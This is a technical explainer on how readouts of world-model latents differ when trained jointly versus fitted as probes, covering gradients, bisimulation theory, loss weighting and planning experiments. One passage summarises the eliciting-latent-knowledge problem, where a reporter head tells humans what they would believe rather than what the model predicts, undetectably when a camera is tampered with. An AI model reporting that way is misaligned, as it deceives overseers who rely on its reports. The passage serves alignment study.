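# Joint Consequence Heads and Frozen-Latent Probes: Two Ways to Read What a World Model Predicts

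## What are consequence heads and probes, and how do they differ?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change under given actions. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking one. Many recent world models make their predictions using latents, which are learned vectors of numbers that represent situations. The individual numbers need not mean anything on their own, so people need a readout to know what the model predicts. A readout is a small network that turns a latent into a statement about a consequence, such as whether a ball will hit a block.

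A consequence head, or joint head, is a readout trained together with the world model, so that its errors also change the model. A probe is a readout fitted without changing the model. Training a joint head can bring information into the latent that ordinary training would have left out, but it also changes what people wanted to examine. A probe can use only the information already in the latent.

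### The parts of a latent world model

Suppose a robot pushes a ball across a floor with a block in or near its path, and a model has to predict whether the push will cause a collision. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a similar scene. In one pair of images, only the block's position differs, and the same action is dangerous in one and safe in the other. A model that doesn't retain the block's position cannot predict both outcomes correctly.

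A camera films the scene. The encoder turns each picture into a latent, and the predictor computes the next latent from the current latent and an action. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the two steps as

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

where oₜ is the picture at time t, aₜ is the push and zₜ is the latent. The hat marks a predicted latent, which comes from the predictor and stands for an imagined future and not for a real observation. The compression is heavy. For scenes of bouncing balls, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, feed the encoder colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, about 12,000 values, and get back a latent of 128.

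Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, reserves the term "world model" for systems whose latent summarises more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of actions. For example, if a robot pushes harder, the predicted latent must change. Many networks that compress images don't meet these criteria.

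LeWorldModel learns from recordings of pictures and actions, without labels. Training minimizes a number called the loss, which is mainly the squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the picture that actually came next, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². With this term alone, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every picture the same latent, which would make the predictions useless. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues add a term that pushes the latents of many pictures towards a Gaussian distribution. Neither term refers explicitly to balls, blocks or collisions, so if the latent comes to encode the block's position, that is a result of minimizing these two terms.

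The planner is a separate part that chooses the actions. The encoder gives it one latent for the current picture and one for a picture of the goal. The planner draws many candidate sequences of pushes at random. For each sequence, the predictor predicts the latent after the first push, uses it as input for the next push, and continues to the end of the sequence. This chain of predictions is an imagined rollout. The planner scores each rollout by the distance between its last predicted latent and the goal latent, keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats. In the ball scenes, Zhu and colleagues sample 100 sequences, keep 10 and run 20 rounds. Errors build up along a rollout, so Maes and colleagues execute only the first few planned actions before planning again from a new picture.

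*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates these roles by calling the world model descriptive and the planner normative. This separation helps find the cause of a failure. If the ball hits the block, the predictor may have got the ball's path wrong, or the predicted path may have been right but the planner's score had no penalty for collisions.

### The joint loss and the path of the gradient

A collision readout needs labels. For each recorded push, y = 1 if the ball hit the block and y = 0 if it did not. The readout outputs a probability p, and a common loss for it is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to the label. With a joint head, training minimises a single sum:

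L = L_world + λ·L_head

L_world is the world model's own loss, L_head is the readout's loss, and λ is a fixed number that sets how strongly the labels shape the latent. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, uses this form with a squared error for L_head. The added part is a joint head because its errors change the network, though the title and some of this literature call it a probe.

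Training adjusts the parameters, the millions of numbers inside the networks. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, and training moves each parameter a small step the other way. To compute the gradient, software works backwards from the loss through every calculation that led to it. From a collision head, the path runs through the head into the latent, and from there into whatever produced the latent. For the encoder's parameters θ, the gradient is

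∂L_world/∂θ + λ·∂L_head/∂θ

and through the second term the collision labels change the encoder.

A stop-gradient removes that term. It passes values forward unchanged but returns a zero gradient in the backward pass, which blocks the training signal from flowing back (*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, 2026). In an example from the documentation of JAX, a machine-learning library, the square of 3 is 9 and its gradient is 6. With a stop-gradient around the 3, the result is still 9, but the gradient is 0 because the software treats the 3 as a constant. If engineers put a stop-gradient between the latent and the collision readout, the readout still receives the full latent and learns from its errors, but the world model trains as though the readout were absent. λ then only rescales the readout's own steps.

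The table shows which losses train which parts in four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Encoder learns from | Predictor learns from | Readout learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head gradients reach encoder and predictor | L_world and L_head | L_world and L_head | L_head |
| Head gradients reach the encoder only | L_world and L_head | L_world | L_head |
| Readout trains alongside the model, behind a stop-gradient | L_world | L_world | L_head |
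| Readout trains after the model is frozen | nothing further | nothing further | L_head |

The upper two rows differ in what the head reads. When a head reads predicted latents, its gradients flow back through the predictor and then the encoder. Zhu and colleagues train a head to recover features of the balls' positions from both latents of real pictures and predicted latents, with a weight for each. Errors on predicted latents update the predictor and the encoder but not the head, because they feared that training the head on predictions could make it unstable.

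A head that reads only the latents of real pictures does not train the predictor directly. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, attach such a head to LeWorldModel, train it to predict physical quantities with a loss weight of 0.1, and discard it after training. The head still affects the predictor indirectly, because its gradients change the encoder's latents, which are the predictor's targets. Zahorodnii's network fits neither row because its encoder is already frozen when the head is added, and the head's gradients reach only the recurrent network that makes the predictions.

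A readout can learn during the model's training and still be a probe if a stop-gradient keeps its loss from changing the model. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) modifies Dreamer, a family of agents whose world model normally learns by reconstructing its input, to learn without reconstruction. To see what the latents encode, Hauri and Zenke train a decoder that draws images from them behind a stop-gradient, so the decoder doesn't affect the latents. In a separate run, they block the reward predictor's gradients, which turns a joint head into a probe and leaves the other losses unchanged.

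Stop-gradients also appear inside L_world, where designers use them to stabilise training or keep the latents from collapsing to a single value. Dreamer-CDP has several, while LeWorldModel has none. Whether a readout shapes the latent therefore depends on where the stop-gradient sits.

The bottom row is the simplest to reason about because the model no longer changes. *ContactGuard* (2026) covers a robot about to close its gripper on an object. The frozen predictor runs several steps ahead under the recorded actions, and a linear probe turns the predicted latent into a probability that the grasp will fail. For the ball, the same probe would multiply each number in the predicted latent by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability of collision. *ATM* (2026) also freezes the encoder and predictor before fitting any probes, so that the scores measure what is accessible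 in the latent rather than how well a jointly trained head performs. Other researchers treat the choice as a practical one. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train their failure classifier jointly with one world model, but for another they train it after the world model has been trained.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

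The readout's output is accurate if it matches what happens in the world, and faithful if it matches what the world model predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. For example, an output of "no collision" for some push is accurate if the ball doesn't collide with anything, and faithful if the world model predicted that it wouldn't.

Suppose the training recordings came from a rough floor, but the floor is now polished. In the predicted latent, the ball stops short of the block, so the readout outputs "no collision". The robot pushes the ball, and it slides into the block. The readout accurately reported the predicted latent, so the error was in the predictor.

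Suppose the floor and the push are the same, but the readout is different. In the training data, balls nearly always hit blocks that stood in the left-hand corner, so this readout learned to rely on the corner and ignore where the ball ends up. In this case the block is in the left-hand corner, so the readout outputs "collision", and a collision follows. The report is accurate but unfaithful, because the predicted latent still has the ball stopping short. Anyone who trusted the report would think the model had predicted the collision, but a planner that scores only the predicted latents would still treat the push as harmless.

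For a yes-or-no question, a readout's accuracy and faithfulness differ only when the model's forecast is wrong. If the model correctly predicts a collision, every accurate report is also faithful. Pushes that the model predicts well therefore can't distinguish a readout that tracks the forecast from one that derives the answer another way. Even so, the labels for both joint heads and probes usually come from real outcomes.

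*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show and a second head, the "reporter", answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its place. One possible reporter translates the predictor's information into human terms. Another works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If the human labellers make no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly and have the same loss, so the labels do not favour the faithful one. Their answers differ only when a plan involves tampering with the camera in a way that people cannot see.

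The term "faithfulness" comes from research on explaining model decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, or how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that even an objectively correct explanation may be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. Faithfulness is a narrower requirement for a consequence readout, which must match the model's forecast but need not retrace the steps behind it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses the word differently, calling a world model faithful when its latent predictions agree with the encoding of what really happened. That compares the model with its environment, so in the terms above it concerns the accuracy of the forecast.

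### Three questions about a readout

Experiments on readouts bear on three different questions, and a good result on one of them does not settle the others:

- Is the information present in the latent?
- Does the readout report the model's forecast?
- Does the planner use it?

Information is present in a latent if some readout can recover it. Suppose the encoder gives the same latent to a scene with the block in the ball's path and to a scene with the block off to one side. As Mootz and colleagues point out, every readout of that latent must then give both scenes the same answer for the same push. A better probe will not help, but a different encoder might, provided the camera saw the block. A probe can also be so powerful that it computes the physics itself, in which case the latent holds the inputs to the prediction but the probe makes it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*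 (2025) describes probes as simple functions, typically linear, and notes that this restriction avoids trivial results.

Finding the block's position in the latent of a real picture shows what the encoder preserves but not what the predictor produces, so Cheung and He apply their readout to predicted latents. When that kind of readout is wrong, it is hard to tell where the error arose. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) treats encoding, prediction and decoding as stages that can each fail separately. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which decodes LeWorldModel's predictions with a probe, attributes errors to the model and probe together and does not try to separate their contributions. A forecast can be examined only through a readout or some other measure, so testing whether a readout is faithful requires evidence besides the readout itself.

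A readout can also be faithful for every push and still have no effect on what the robot does. The planner in LeWorldModel scores a rollout by its distance from the goal latent, so adding a collision readout does not change the score. Zhu and colleagues describe a planner that uses its readout directly. A head estimates the position of every ball at each step of the rollout, and the planner adds a penalty proportional to (2r − d)² whenever the distance d between the centres of the controlled ball and another ball, both of radius r, is less than 2r.

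Without such a link, the same information might still affect the planner through the distance to the goal, but a probe score cannot show whether it does. Kim says it is a common evaluation mistake to treat probes of a representation as evidence about planning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. In the ball example, that would mean changing the block's position in the latent and checking whether the planner picks a different push.

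## How do a head's gradients change what a world model represents?

Training a world model only to predict its next latent favours latents that are easy to predict, whether or not they contain anything useful, and the model can end up giving every picture the same latent. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs next-latent prediction with another condition, such as predicting rewards.

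A joint head supplies such a condition, because its loss can fall to zero only if the latent contains what the head needs to answer correctly. A collision head can add much more to the latent than whether the ball is touching the block, because the predictor has to compute the next latent, including the part the head reads, from the current one.

### Which pictures must get different latents

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*. Their theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the latent of the next picture instead of the picture itself. LeWorldModel is one of them. The model in the theorem has an encoder E, a predictor T and a head P. The head learns a target p(o), a value attached to each picture o, such as 1 if the ball is touching the block and 0 if not. Training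 minimises the prediction loss (the dynamics loss) plus the head's weighted loss. The dynamics loss contains no stop-gradients, and no extra term spreads the latents out.

The theorem relies on bisimulation, a way of defining when two situations behave alike. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that taking action a in picture o always leads to the same next picture, f(o, a). Two pictures are bisimilar if

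- they have the same target, and
- for every action, the two pictures that follow are also bisimilar.

This definition refers to itself, so Yu and colleagues start by finding the pairs of pictures that are not bisimilar. They list every pair whose targets differ, then add every pair from which some action leads to a pair already on the list, and repeat this step until the list stops growing. The remaining pairs are bisimilar, because no sequence of actions applied to both pictures produces different targets.

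Suppose two pictures show a ball at rest, one with the block directly ahead and one with the block off to the side. The ball isn't touching the block in either picture, so both targets are 0. A push forward causes a collision in only one of them, so the pair joins the list in the second round. Two pictures that differ only in the colour of the wall never join the list.

According to the theorem, if both losses are zero for every picture and action, any two pictures that are not bisimilar have different latents. The proof starts with pairs of pictures whose targets differ now. If two such pictures had the same latent, the head would give the same answer for both and be wrong on at least one, so its loss could not be zero.

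Now suppose the targets differ only after k actions. By the argument just given, the latents at that point must differ. The latents one action earlier must differ too, because a perfect predictor outputs the actual next latents, and it would output equal ones if given equal latents and the same action. Applying this step k times shows that the latents of the original pictures must also differ.

A head with a yes-or-no target can therefore require the latent to store the block's position, the ball's speed and anything else that determines whether a collision will happen. At zero loss, the head is also correct on predicted latents, because P(T(E(o), a)) = P(E(f(o, a))) = p(f(o, a)). Its outputs are then both accurate and faithful.

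The theorem makes the strong assumption that training is perfect. It doesn't specify how much loss can remain before two pictures end up with the same latent. It also sets no minimum distance between different latents, so a linear probe, or a planner that compares distances, could still miss the difference. The theorem also doesn't require bisimilar pictures to share a latent, so the latent can still encode the colour of the wall after training.

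Yu and colleagues also prove a version for a finite set of recordings. It covers a pair of pictures only if the recordings show the difference between them. For a future collision, the recordings must include the same action taken from both pictures. If nobody recorded a push towards the block, the two scenes in the example may share a latent. This limits the result for hazards, because people collecting data have good reason to avoid dangerous actions. More recordings can add to the pairs it covers but never remove any.

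### Nine clusters from a yes-or-no reward

To test the theorem, Yu and colleagues built a small environment in which each picture shows between zero and eight objects and each action adds or removes one. The objects keep their shape and colour throughout an episode, but their positions change at random after every action. The reward is 1 when the picture shows exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. The head predicts this reward, and the training data come from random actions.

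The reward has only two values, but the theorem implies at least nine different latents, one for each count. For example, pictures with three and five objects both have a reward of 0, but adding an object produces a reward only for the picture with three. Pictures with zero and one object differ in how many additions it takes to reach four.

Yu and colleagues compared encoders trained on different losses. They also trained a decoder behind a stop-gradient to see which details of the pictures it could recover.

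| Encoder learns from | Latents | What the detached decoder recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics loss only | One compact cluster | Not reported |
| Reward loss only | Coarse groups of roughly 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects | No shape, colour or position |
| Dynamics and reward losses | Nine clusters, one for each count | No shape, colour or position |
| Dynamics loss and a head with 256 random targets | Separate latents, not organised by count | Position, and some shape and colour |

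The paper cites earlier work on video models for the collapse under the dynamics loss alone. The random targets in the last row are a fixed linear function of the picture, so almost every pair of pictures is non-bisimilar. Changing the head's target therefore changed what the latent kept, while the environment and the dynamics loss stayed the same.

The encoder discards the positions because they change at random. The predictor cannot foresee them, so a latent that contained them would keep the dynamics loss above zero. (Only the count is deterministic in this environment, so the environment doesn't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.) Shape and colour stay fixed during an episode and are easy to predict, so neither loss required the encoder to discard them. They may have disappeared anyway because Yu and colleagues used a 69-layer encoder specifically to encourage bisimilar pictures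 to merge.

The experiment supports the theorem, but the encoder sometimes spread compact clusters into large blobs during training, and the published plots show the clusters at their most compact. The run trained on the reward loss alone also needed a much lower learning rate to converge, so it differs from the other runs in learning rate as well as loss. The decoder's failures are weaker evidence than its successes, since a larger decoder might have recovered details that this one missed.

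### When the latent has too little room

The theorem assumes that the latent can hold every distinction it needs. A small example shows what happens when it can't. Suppose each picture has two independent features: scenery s, with variance 4, and hazard h, with variance 1. The encoder must compress them into one number,

z = √(1 − t)·s + √t·h

where t, between 0 and 1, is the squared weight on the hazard. At t = 0 the latent contains only scenery, and at t = 1 only hazard. The variance of z is 4(1 − t) + t = 4 − 3t.

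The best linear readout of z explains 16(1 − t)/(4 − 3t) of the scenery's variance and t/(4 − 3t) of the hazard's. Suppose ordinary training maximises the sum of the two, and a joint head for the hazard adds λ times the hazard variance explained. The total score is

(16 − 15t + λt)/(4 − 3t)

and its slope with respect to t is 4(λ − 3)/(4 − 3t)². The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the slope depends only on λ. Below λ = 3 the score is highest at t = 0, and above it the score is highest at t = 1. At exactly 3, every value of t gives the same score of 4.

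The best latent therefore switches from encoding only the scenery to encoding only the hazard as the weight λ increases. At λ = 2.9, a probe fitted to the frozen latent explains all of the scenery's variance and none of the hazard's, and the joint head does no better on the hazard. At λ = 3.1, a probe recovers the hazard perfectly but none of the scenery. An engineer who tried only weights of 1 and 2 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the head was useless.

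A second latent number removes the conflict because the encoder can store s in one number and h in the other, which gives the maximum score of 5 + λ for every λ. A probe can then read the hazard even at λ = 0, so the joint head was unnecessary.

A switch this sharp is unlikely in practice because real encoders are nonlinear and training rarely reaches an exact optimum. The example also assumes that ordinary training rewards variance, as image reconstruction does. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, analyse the corresponding problem for a linear JEPA, where two features compete for one latent number and predictability matters more. A feature displaces the other more easily if it changes slowly or, when there is no stop-gradient on the target latent, if the action explains its changes well. The latent number can also keep encoding whichever feature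 it encoded first.

A world model is more likely to leave out an object that moves only when something touches it, because the robot's actions explain little of the object's movement. Ren and colleagues simulated an arm and such an object, and gave the model a latent too small to represent both. When they trained it without a stop-gradient and with a term that only kept the latents from shrinking, the model retained the arm but lost the object in about half of the runs. A model could just as easily lose a block that a ball occasionally hits.

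A latent can also leave out information when it seems large enough to hold it. Zhu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on scenes with one ball that the actions control and another that moves by itself. The latent has 128 numbers, far more than two positions require. They then compared pairs of pictures to check whether a larger distance between latents went with a larger difference in each ball's position. Without a head, the rank correlation was 0.423 for the ball that moves by itself and −0.010 for the controlled one. They call this "physical representation laziness", because the latents vary but leave out something the task needs.

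Adding the position head raised the correlation for the controlled ball to 0.431 and lowered it for the free ball to 0.325. The decrease doesn't prove that the latent lost information about the free ball, because a distance that reflects two positions instead of one tends to correlate less with either. In scenes with six free balls, where the original latents tracked almost nothing, the head raised both correlations.

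### Loss weight and head size

In the one-number example, the switching point depends on the scenery's variance. If that variance is V instead of 4, the switch happens at λ = V − 1, so a variance of 100 requires a weight above 99. Losses in actual world models can be just as unequal.

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with DreamerV2, whose image decoder and reward head are both joint heads. The image loss adds up errors over every pixel and colour channel, while the reward loss measures error in a single number. With the default weight of 1 on each, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss.

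Ma and colleagues tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three simulated robot tasks. Increasing the weight let agents learn from much less experience, and the latents predicted the environment's true state more accurately. In one task, a robot had to pull up a lever. With a weight of 1, the world model learned a false association between the movements of the arm and the lever, and it predicted the wrong outcome and reward when an attempt failed. A weight of 100 corrected this. Training on the reward without the image loss also worked poorly, and results varied widely between runs.

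Their solution was to let training set the weights. For each loss L, they introduced a positive number σ and minimised

L/σ + log σ

which is smallest when σ equals the average value of L. Every loss then contributes about 1 after scaling, whatever its original size. Because a tiny loss would receive an enormous weight, they replaced log σ with log(1 + σ). For an average loss of 0.01, this lowers the weight from 100 to about 9.5. On visual robot tasks, the method improved Dreamer's results by 10 to 69 percentage points.

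A loss weight therefore means little without the size of the loss. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 for their position head. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used weights from 0.001 to 0.1 for extra heads on a clothes-folding robot policy, compared with 1 for the main loss on actions. These linear heads predicted quantities such as the probability of success and the distances between points on the garment one second later. All the heads sent gradients into the shared network, and Larchenko kept the weights small so that these gradients wouldn't dominate. The heads still overfitted heavily and needed extra regularisation. The policy won the simulation round of an international competition, but Larchenko did not test the weights separately, so the win is not evidence for these values.

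The size of the head matters because the latent has to represent whatever the head needs but can't calculate. Suppose the latent stores the positions of the ball and the block as separate numbers. A linear head can only take a weighted sum of these numbers, which isn't enough to tell whether the two objects are close in every arrangement, so its gradients push the encoder to represent closeness directly. A larger head can calculate closeness from the two positions, so its loss can be low without any change to the latent. After training, a linear probe would find closeness in the model trained with the linear head but perhaps not in the other, even if both heads were equally accurate.

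Zhu and colleagues also found that laziness began to return with slightly deeper heads, so they kept theirs as shallow as possible. It has two layers, which convert the 128 latent numbers into 64 and then 18 outputs. DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, gives its reward head only one layer. The disadvantage of a small head is that if the target is complicated, its gradients may reorganise the latent around an answer that a larger head could have calculated from what the latent already contained.

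### What happens when the gradients are blocked

The most direct way to measure the effect of a head's gradients is to block only those gradients. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) did this for DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one version, they stopped the gradients of the reward and value (total expected future reward) predictions from shaping the latents. In another, they blocked the gradients of the input reconstruction instead. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, whereas many earlier algorithms had relied mostly on reward and value gradients.

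One likely reason is that a latent able to reconstruct a picture already contains most of the information for predicting reward, so the reward head can learn without changing it. But the experiment used the default loss weights. HarmonyDream's automatic weighting also improved DreamerV3, which suggests the default weights had kept the reward gradients too weak to show their full effect. Ma and colleagues expected the largest benefits where small objects matter or backgrounds are distracting, and only marginal ones in clean scenes with prominent objects. A collision with a small block is closer to the first case.

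Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, had already tried removing the reconstruction gradients permanently. They trained the latents through heads that predicted the reward, the value, whether the episode would continue and which action the agent had just taken. A decoder behind a stop-gradient could still produce accurate images of predictions 59 steps ahead, so training with these heads had preserved much of the scene. The action head probably helped, since identifying an action requires knowing what moved. But the heads did not reliably stop the latents from collapsing, or becoming constant or uninformative, so Burchi and Timofte also needed batch normalisation, which rescales values across a group of training examples. Yu and colleagues' theorem rules out such a collapse only when both losses are zero.

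Ni and colleagues compared two training schedules on 20 small grid-world tasks, in which agents saw only part of the grid and received a reward only on success. In phased training, the encoder learned to predict rewards and either the next latent or the next observation, then stayed frozen while the agent learned values. In end-to-end training, the encoder learned from value gradients as well as from predicting the next latent or observation, and there was no reward head. End-to-end agents learned at least as efficiently as phased agents, and their advantage was clearest when they predicted latents. Both encoders received information about the task, so the comparison doesn't show how joint training differs from training without a task signal.

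Ni and colleagues also proved why the reward head was unnecessary. The value of an action, Q(z, a), is the immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards, discounted by a factor γ. Rearranging this gives

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ·E[max Q(z′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next latents z′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. If a latent gives the correct optimal values and supports prediction of the next latent, it must also contain the expected reward. As in Yu and colleagues' theorem, combining one target with prediction brings in information that no head was directly trained to report.

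Their experiments on simulated robots also tested training without stop-gradients, where gradients flow through the target latents as they do in Yu and colleagues' model. The 50-dimensional latents came to vary in far fewer than 50 independent directions, and the agents performed worse, even though the value loss was also shaping the encoder. A model can therefore keep different situations apart while using little of its latent space.

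More recent results show that the effects of separate gradients don't simply add up. *MA-JEPA* (2026) trains teams of agents using gradients from predictions of outcomes (reward and termination) and from predictions of future latents. When both shaped each agent's own representation, the average win rate over three maps was 77.0%. It was 73.9% with neither, but only 71.1% with outcome gradients alone and 69.8% with latent-prediction gradients alone. Each setting had only three training runs and the results varied by map, so the exact order is uncertain.

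A head's gradients can also change the images a model generates. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), removing a jointly trained reward head from a video world model reduced the visual alignment of its predictions by about 30%. In other cases, the head's gradients hardly change the final forecasts. *ForeDrive* (2026) compares a driving model whose planning loss trains the predictor with one where a stop-gradient prevents this. The planning loss trains the encoder in both. Adding the stop-gradient raised the driving score from 89.2 to 89.6, while probes of the two final world models gave nearly identical results. The main difference came early in training, when the model without the stop-gradient took longer to predict future latents more accurately than copying the current latent would.

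## Do jointly trained heads make predictions and plans better?

Joint heads have improved predictions and plans in most experiments that compare models with and without them, but the gains in planning success range from zero to 91 percentage points. The largest gains came where the ordinary latent lacked information the planner needed.

If engineers add a head to a finished model and keep training, some of the gains may come from the extra training rather than the head. A control model that gets the same extra training without the head tests for this. Even if the model with the head does better, the head may only speed up learning, in which case the control would catch up with more training.

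### Lower prediction error

Zahorodnii studied prediction without a planner, using the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The model receives 180 simulated lidar readings, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. A frozen encoder compresses them into 8 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next 8 numbers from the current 8 and the action. During training, linear heads on the recurrent network learned to recover the bird's height, vertical speed and angle.

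For each weight λ on the heads' loss, Zahorodnii trained 20 networks from different random starting points. Prediction error fell on both training and test games as λ rose to 64, whereas we would expect it to rise if the heads had taken up capacity needed for prediction. At λ = 64, a network with heads predicted about as well as one twice its size without them. The errors are directly comparable because the encoder was frozen, so all the networks predicted the same 8 numbers.

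Training with the heads also made other features of the game easier to recover. When the model was trained without heads, probes recovered these features no better than from a network with random weights.

To test longer forecasts, Zahorodnii replaced the networks' game input with their own predictions. Error grew more slowly in networks with heads while the bird was flying between pipes, but not while it was passing through the first pair. Zahorodnii suggests that the game is less predictable there. The bird is also most likely to hit something there, so the heads didn't slow the growth in error where a collision forecast would matter most.

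Extra training steps don't explain the lower error, because Zahorodnii compared networks after equal numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. But the heads also stabilised training. Among networks with 256 units, 62.5% of those with heads reached epoch 500 without diverging, compared with 10% of those without. Some of the benefit may come from steadier training rather than from anything the network learned about the bird. Heads trained on shuffled labels would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include them.

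*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a similar improvement for video models trained for the same number of updates. One of its extra objectives is inverse dynamics, or inferring an action from the latents before and after it. This objective reduced next-latent prediction error by 33%, compared with 9% for a change to the image decoder alone. The gains on long rollouts shrank with a larger world model, which fits Zahorodnii's finding that heads can partly substitute for model size.

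Prediction errors are harder to compare when the extra objective changes the encoder, because a model can lower its error by making its latents easier to predict, even if they become less useful.

This problem affects one of the largest reported improvements. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds two heads to LeWorldModel and calls the result PSG-JEPA. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, each model predicted 30 steps ahead from three pictures and the recorded actions. The heads reduced the mean squared error from 0.1488 to 0.0485. Both models use LeWorldModel's Gaussian term, so PSG-JEPA probably didn't lower the error by shrinking its latents. But the two sets of latents may contain different information, so the error alone can't show which forecasts are more useful.

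### When the latent leaves out the controlled ball

Zhu and colleagues tested planning in the scenes where LeWorldModel tracked a ball that moves by itself but not the ball that the actions control. The planner had to bring the controlled ball within one pixel of a target, using a plan of 4, 6 or 8 steps and no replanning. They discarded the head before planning and ran 200 episodes for each of five planning seeds. The table gives success rates for models trained with and without the head.

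| Free balls | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% with, 1.1% without | 78.7% with, 0.2% without | 62.1% with, 0.0% without |
| 3 | 81.2% with, 2.7% without | 59.4% with, 0.8% without | 29.4% with, 0.0% without |
| 6 | 67.2% with, 1.9% without | 43.7% with, 0.1% without | 13.0% with, 0.4% without |

The paper's tables give different values for one baseline. With three free balls and four steps, accuracy without the head is 2.7% in the main results but 1.1% in the ablations, the same as the one-ball baseline. The paper's stated improvement of 78.5 points matches the 2.7% figure. The gain is very large with either figure.

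Probes on the frozen latents help explain the failures. With one free ball and no head, the correlation between the controlled ball's true position and the probe's estimate was 0.16 for a linear probe and 0.06 for a small nonlinear one. With the head, both correlations exceeded 0.99. Without the head, the latent either lacked the position or stored it in a form that neither probe could use. Comparing latents therefore gave the planner almost no information about whether the ball had reached the target.

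Alongside the improvement, the latent distances tracked the free ball's position less closely. A linear probe could still read the position well, with its correlation falling only from 0.997 to 0.995. With three free balls, however, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.86, even though the head's targets included those balls. That loss could matter for a planner that has to avoid the balls.

Both models trained for 200 epochs, so the model with the head had no extra training steps. The type of position head also mattered. The free balls look identical, so a head that predicts each ball's position needs a rule for matching predictions to balls. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by having the head predict sums over the balls, which don't depend on their order. When they instead used a standard matching algorithm, success with three free balls was only 1.7% or 2.6%, depending on how often they repeated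 the matching. Those models planned no better than the baseline, even though they also had a head and labels.

When they applied the head's loss only to latents of real pictures, success with three free balls fell from 81.2% to 73.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the encoder, and a smaller part from teaching the predictor to preserve the positions.

Gains were much smaller on standard tasks that LeWorldModel could already perform:

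| Task | Without head | With head |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block into place) | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Two Room (move between two rooms) | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Reacher (position a two-joint arm) | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 66.4% | 70.0% |

Each success rate covers 250 episodes, so the gain on Two Room is five more successes. The five seeds varied planning but not training, so differences this small could come from a lucky training run. On Push-T and Cube, removing the loss on predicted latents lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point.

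### Choosing what the head predicts

In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) measured small gains more precisely. They trained LeWorldModel with and without heads for ten epochs each, then tested both versions on the same 2,000 planning trials. Their linear heads predicted the quantities that decide whether a trial succeeds. In the stack task, for example, the robot's hand has to end within 2 cm of its goal position and the cubes within 4 cm of theirs. Hara and Suzuki applied the heads to both real and predicted latents, and discarded the heads before planning.

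Heads for every quantity in the success criterion raised success by 5.1 points on stack, 3.5 on Push-T and 3.4 on Cube. On a fourth task, inserting a pod into a coffee machine, success fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Heads for quantities outside the criterion made no significant difference.

Testing both models on the same trials reduces the effect of luck in planning, but not in training. When Hara and Suzuki repeated one of the stack settings with three training seeds, the gains were 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points. All three were positive, but they varied enough that a single run gives little information about the size of the effect.

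Supervising only part of the criterion could reduce success. On stack, a head for the hand alone cut the typical error in reading the hand's position from 3.15 cm to 0.14 cm, yet overall success fell by 1.3 points. That small drop combined a 5.9-point gain in trials where only the hand had to move with an 8.2-point loss in trials where the robot had to carry a cube. The error in reading the position of the bottom cube, which the hand never touches, also rose from 0.96 cm to 3.49 cm.

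Lost information can't be the whole explanation. A head for the cubes alone made the hand's position easier to read, but success in the trials where only the hand had to move still fell by 7.9 points. Hara and Suzuki also tested a frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, and trained only the predictor. The head roughly halved the error in reading the hand's position from predicted latents, but success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. They could not identify the cause.

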